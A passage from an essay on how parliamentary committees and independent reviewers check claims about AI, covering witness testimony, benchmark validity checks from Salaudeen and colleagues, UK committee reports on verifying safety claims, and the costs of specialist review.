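Parliamentary procedure is better at recording what a witness said than at checking whether it is true. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript of evidence to a committee of both Houses of the British Parliament, carries a notice that witnesses have not yet had a chance to correct the record and have 14 days to send corrections to the clerk. The transcript's heading misdates the session to Wednesday 14 January 2025, which was a Tuesday. The hearing took place in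 2026.

Corrections under this system depend mainly on the witness. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on responsible AI, told the committee that most foundational models have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning invented output, and that this does not improve as the models do. She gave no source in that answer. The chair called it a "very comprehensive and important reply", and the next question took up her example of false information entering the health service's records. The committee examined witnesses' interests more thoroughly. The chair began by asking all three witnesses how their organisations were funded, and when the head of an AI company mentioned that his chairman sat in the House of Lords, Baroness Kennedy added that the chairman was also his father. US House of Representatives rules have a similar emphasis, requiring witnesses from outside government to file a CV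 and disclose certain public grants and contracts. Such rules reveal bias, but they do not catch errors made by sincere witnesses with no conflict of interest.

Parliamentary committees do not routinely fact-check written evidence, which is how the House of Lords came to publish Andreessen Horowitz's claim about black boxes. Misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament, but only if it is deliberate.

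Members could test many claims themselves by asking the three questions from Salaudeen and colleagues: what the claim is, what the test was, and whether the two match. Asking what the test was would probably have been enough for the 60% figure. A model may invent very little when summarising a page it has been given and a great deal when asked for obscure references, so a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing the test.

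Salaudeen and colleagues mention a harder case, the claim that an AI model has reached the level of an expert human mathematician because it solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The claim is about mathematical expertise in general. The test consists of short problems that somebody has already solved. To see whether the two match, they suggest five further checks:

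- **Coverage.** Does the test include everything the claim is about? Olympiad problems leave out choosing a question worth asking and working on it for months.
- **Agreement with a known standard.** Do high scorers also do well on an accepted measure of expertise, such as publishing new theorems?
- **The right ability.** Could something else explain the score, such as having seen similar problems in training?
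- **Other settings.** Does the skill carry over to work outside a contest?
- **Consequences.** What happens if people act on the score, for example by replacing a human checker?

When this was published in September 2025, an Olympiad score fell short on at least the first two of the three questions. A year later OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, which is far better evidence of expert ability. The questions had correctly shown that the earlier evidence was inadequate, but they could not show that the claim was false. A legislator who used them to dismiss the claim would have been proved wrong.

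The quality of AI tests matters more now that laws have begun to refer to them. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. They want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare.

Some committees examine witnesses more rigorously by putting their evidence to AI companies. On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why safety concerns had made them leave. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how it put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from the government's AI Security Institute.

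*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework. Two other, closely related gaps are that no law gives the state access to models and that companies need not produce evidence of safety before release. The AI Security Institute tests models only because companies let it. The committee warns that such cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". METR and Anthropic were in a similar position that month. The committee makes recommendations on every gap, suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be needed alongside other measures, and wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. It also hopes that Britain can sell AI testing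 services abroad.

Verifying companies' safety claims would not address most of the errors in this debate. Murphy's tweet, Hancock's references and the letters from Andreessen Horowitz were not claims by a developer about its own model.

Official advisers can help policymakers with claims from any source, and they can get a qualified statement to the Prime Minister intact. On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham answered by reading from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, including its warning that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham kept the qualification because he read out the experts' own words. He also promised to publish the letter that afternoon.

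### What review costs

Review is slow compared with AI progress. METR estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a paper that spends six months in review describes models whose time horizon is well under half that of the newest ones. The best laboratory trial on AI and biology tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. Until reviewed work appears, public claims about the newest models come from people who skip review, whether they are warning of risks or dismissing them.

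Reviewers can also grow too close to the people they review. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, and a reviewer who embarrasses a company may fear not being invited back. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared such reviewers, have had this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming, and he found them too deferential to the banks. METR does not look deferential in its published reviews so far. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and Anthropic's public statement less informative than it should have been. But readers see only the reviews that METR published, and cannot know about criticisms it may have softened or never made.

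Demanding review can also silence people. Those who might warn of an unlikely disaster already expect blame if it doesn't happen, and requiring specialists' approval before they speak would discourage them further. This requirement would most affect junior researchers and small campaign groups, because an investment firm or a senator can get a hearing without anyone's approval.

An outsider could have caught most of the embarrassing errors in anywhere from a few minutes to an afternoon. Simple arithmetic exposes the faults in the ransomware and water figures, and anyone could have tried to open Hancock's references. Months of specialist review make more sense for problems that a careful lay reader cannot see, such as a missing control group or a badly chosen statistical penalty.

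The choice of reader probably matters more than the number of readers. The lawyers who exposed Hancock's references wanted him to be wrong, while people who shared his concern had no reason to check them. A writer can get some of that scrutiny before publication by showing a draft to someone who disagrees. Righetti's acknowledgements include Roger Brent, who co-wrote RAND's argument that today's models increase the risk of biological weapons, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that such weapons are much harder to make than people assume.
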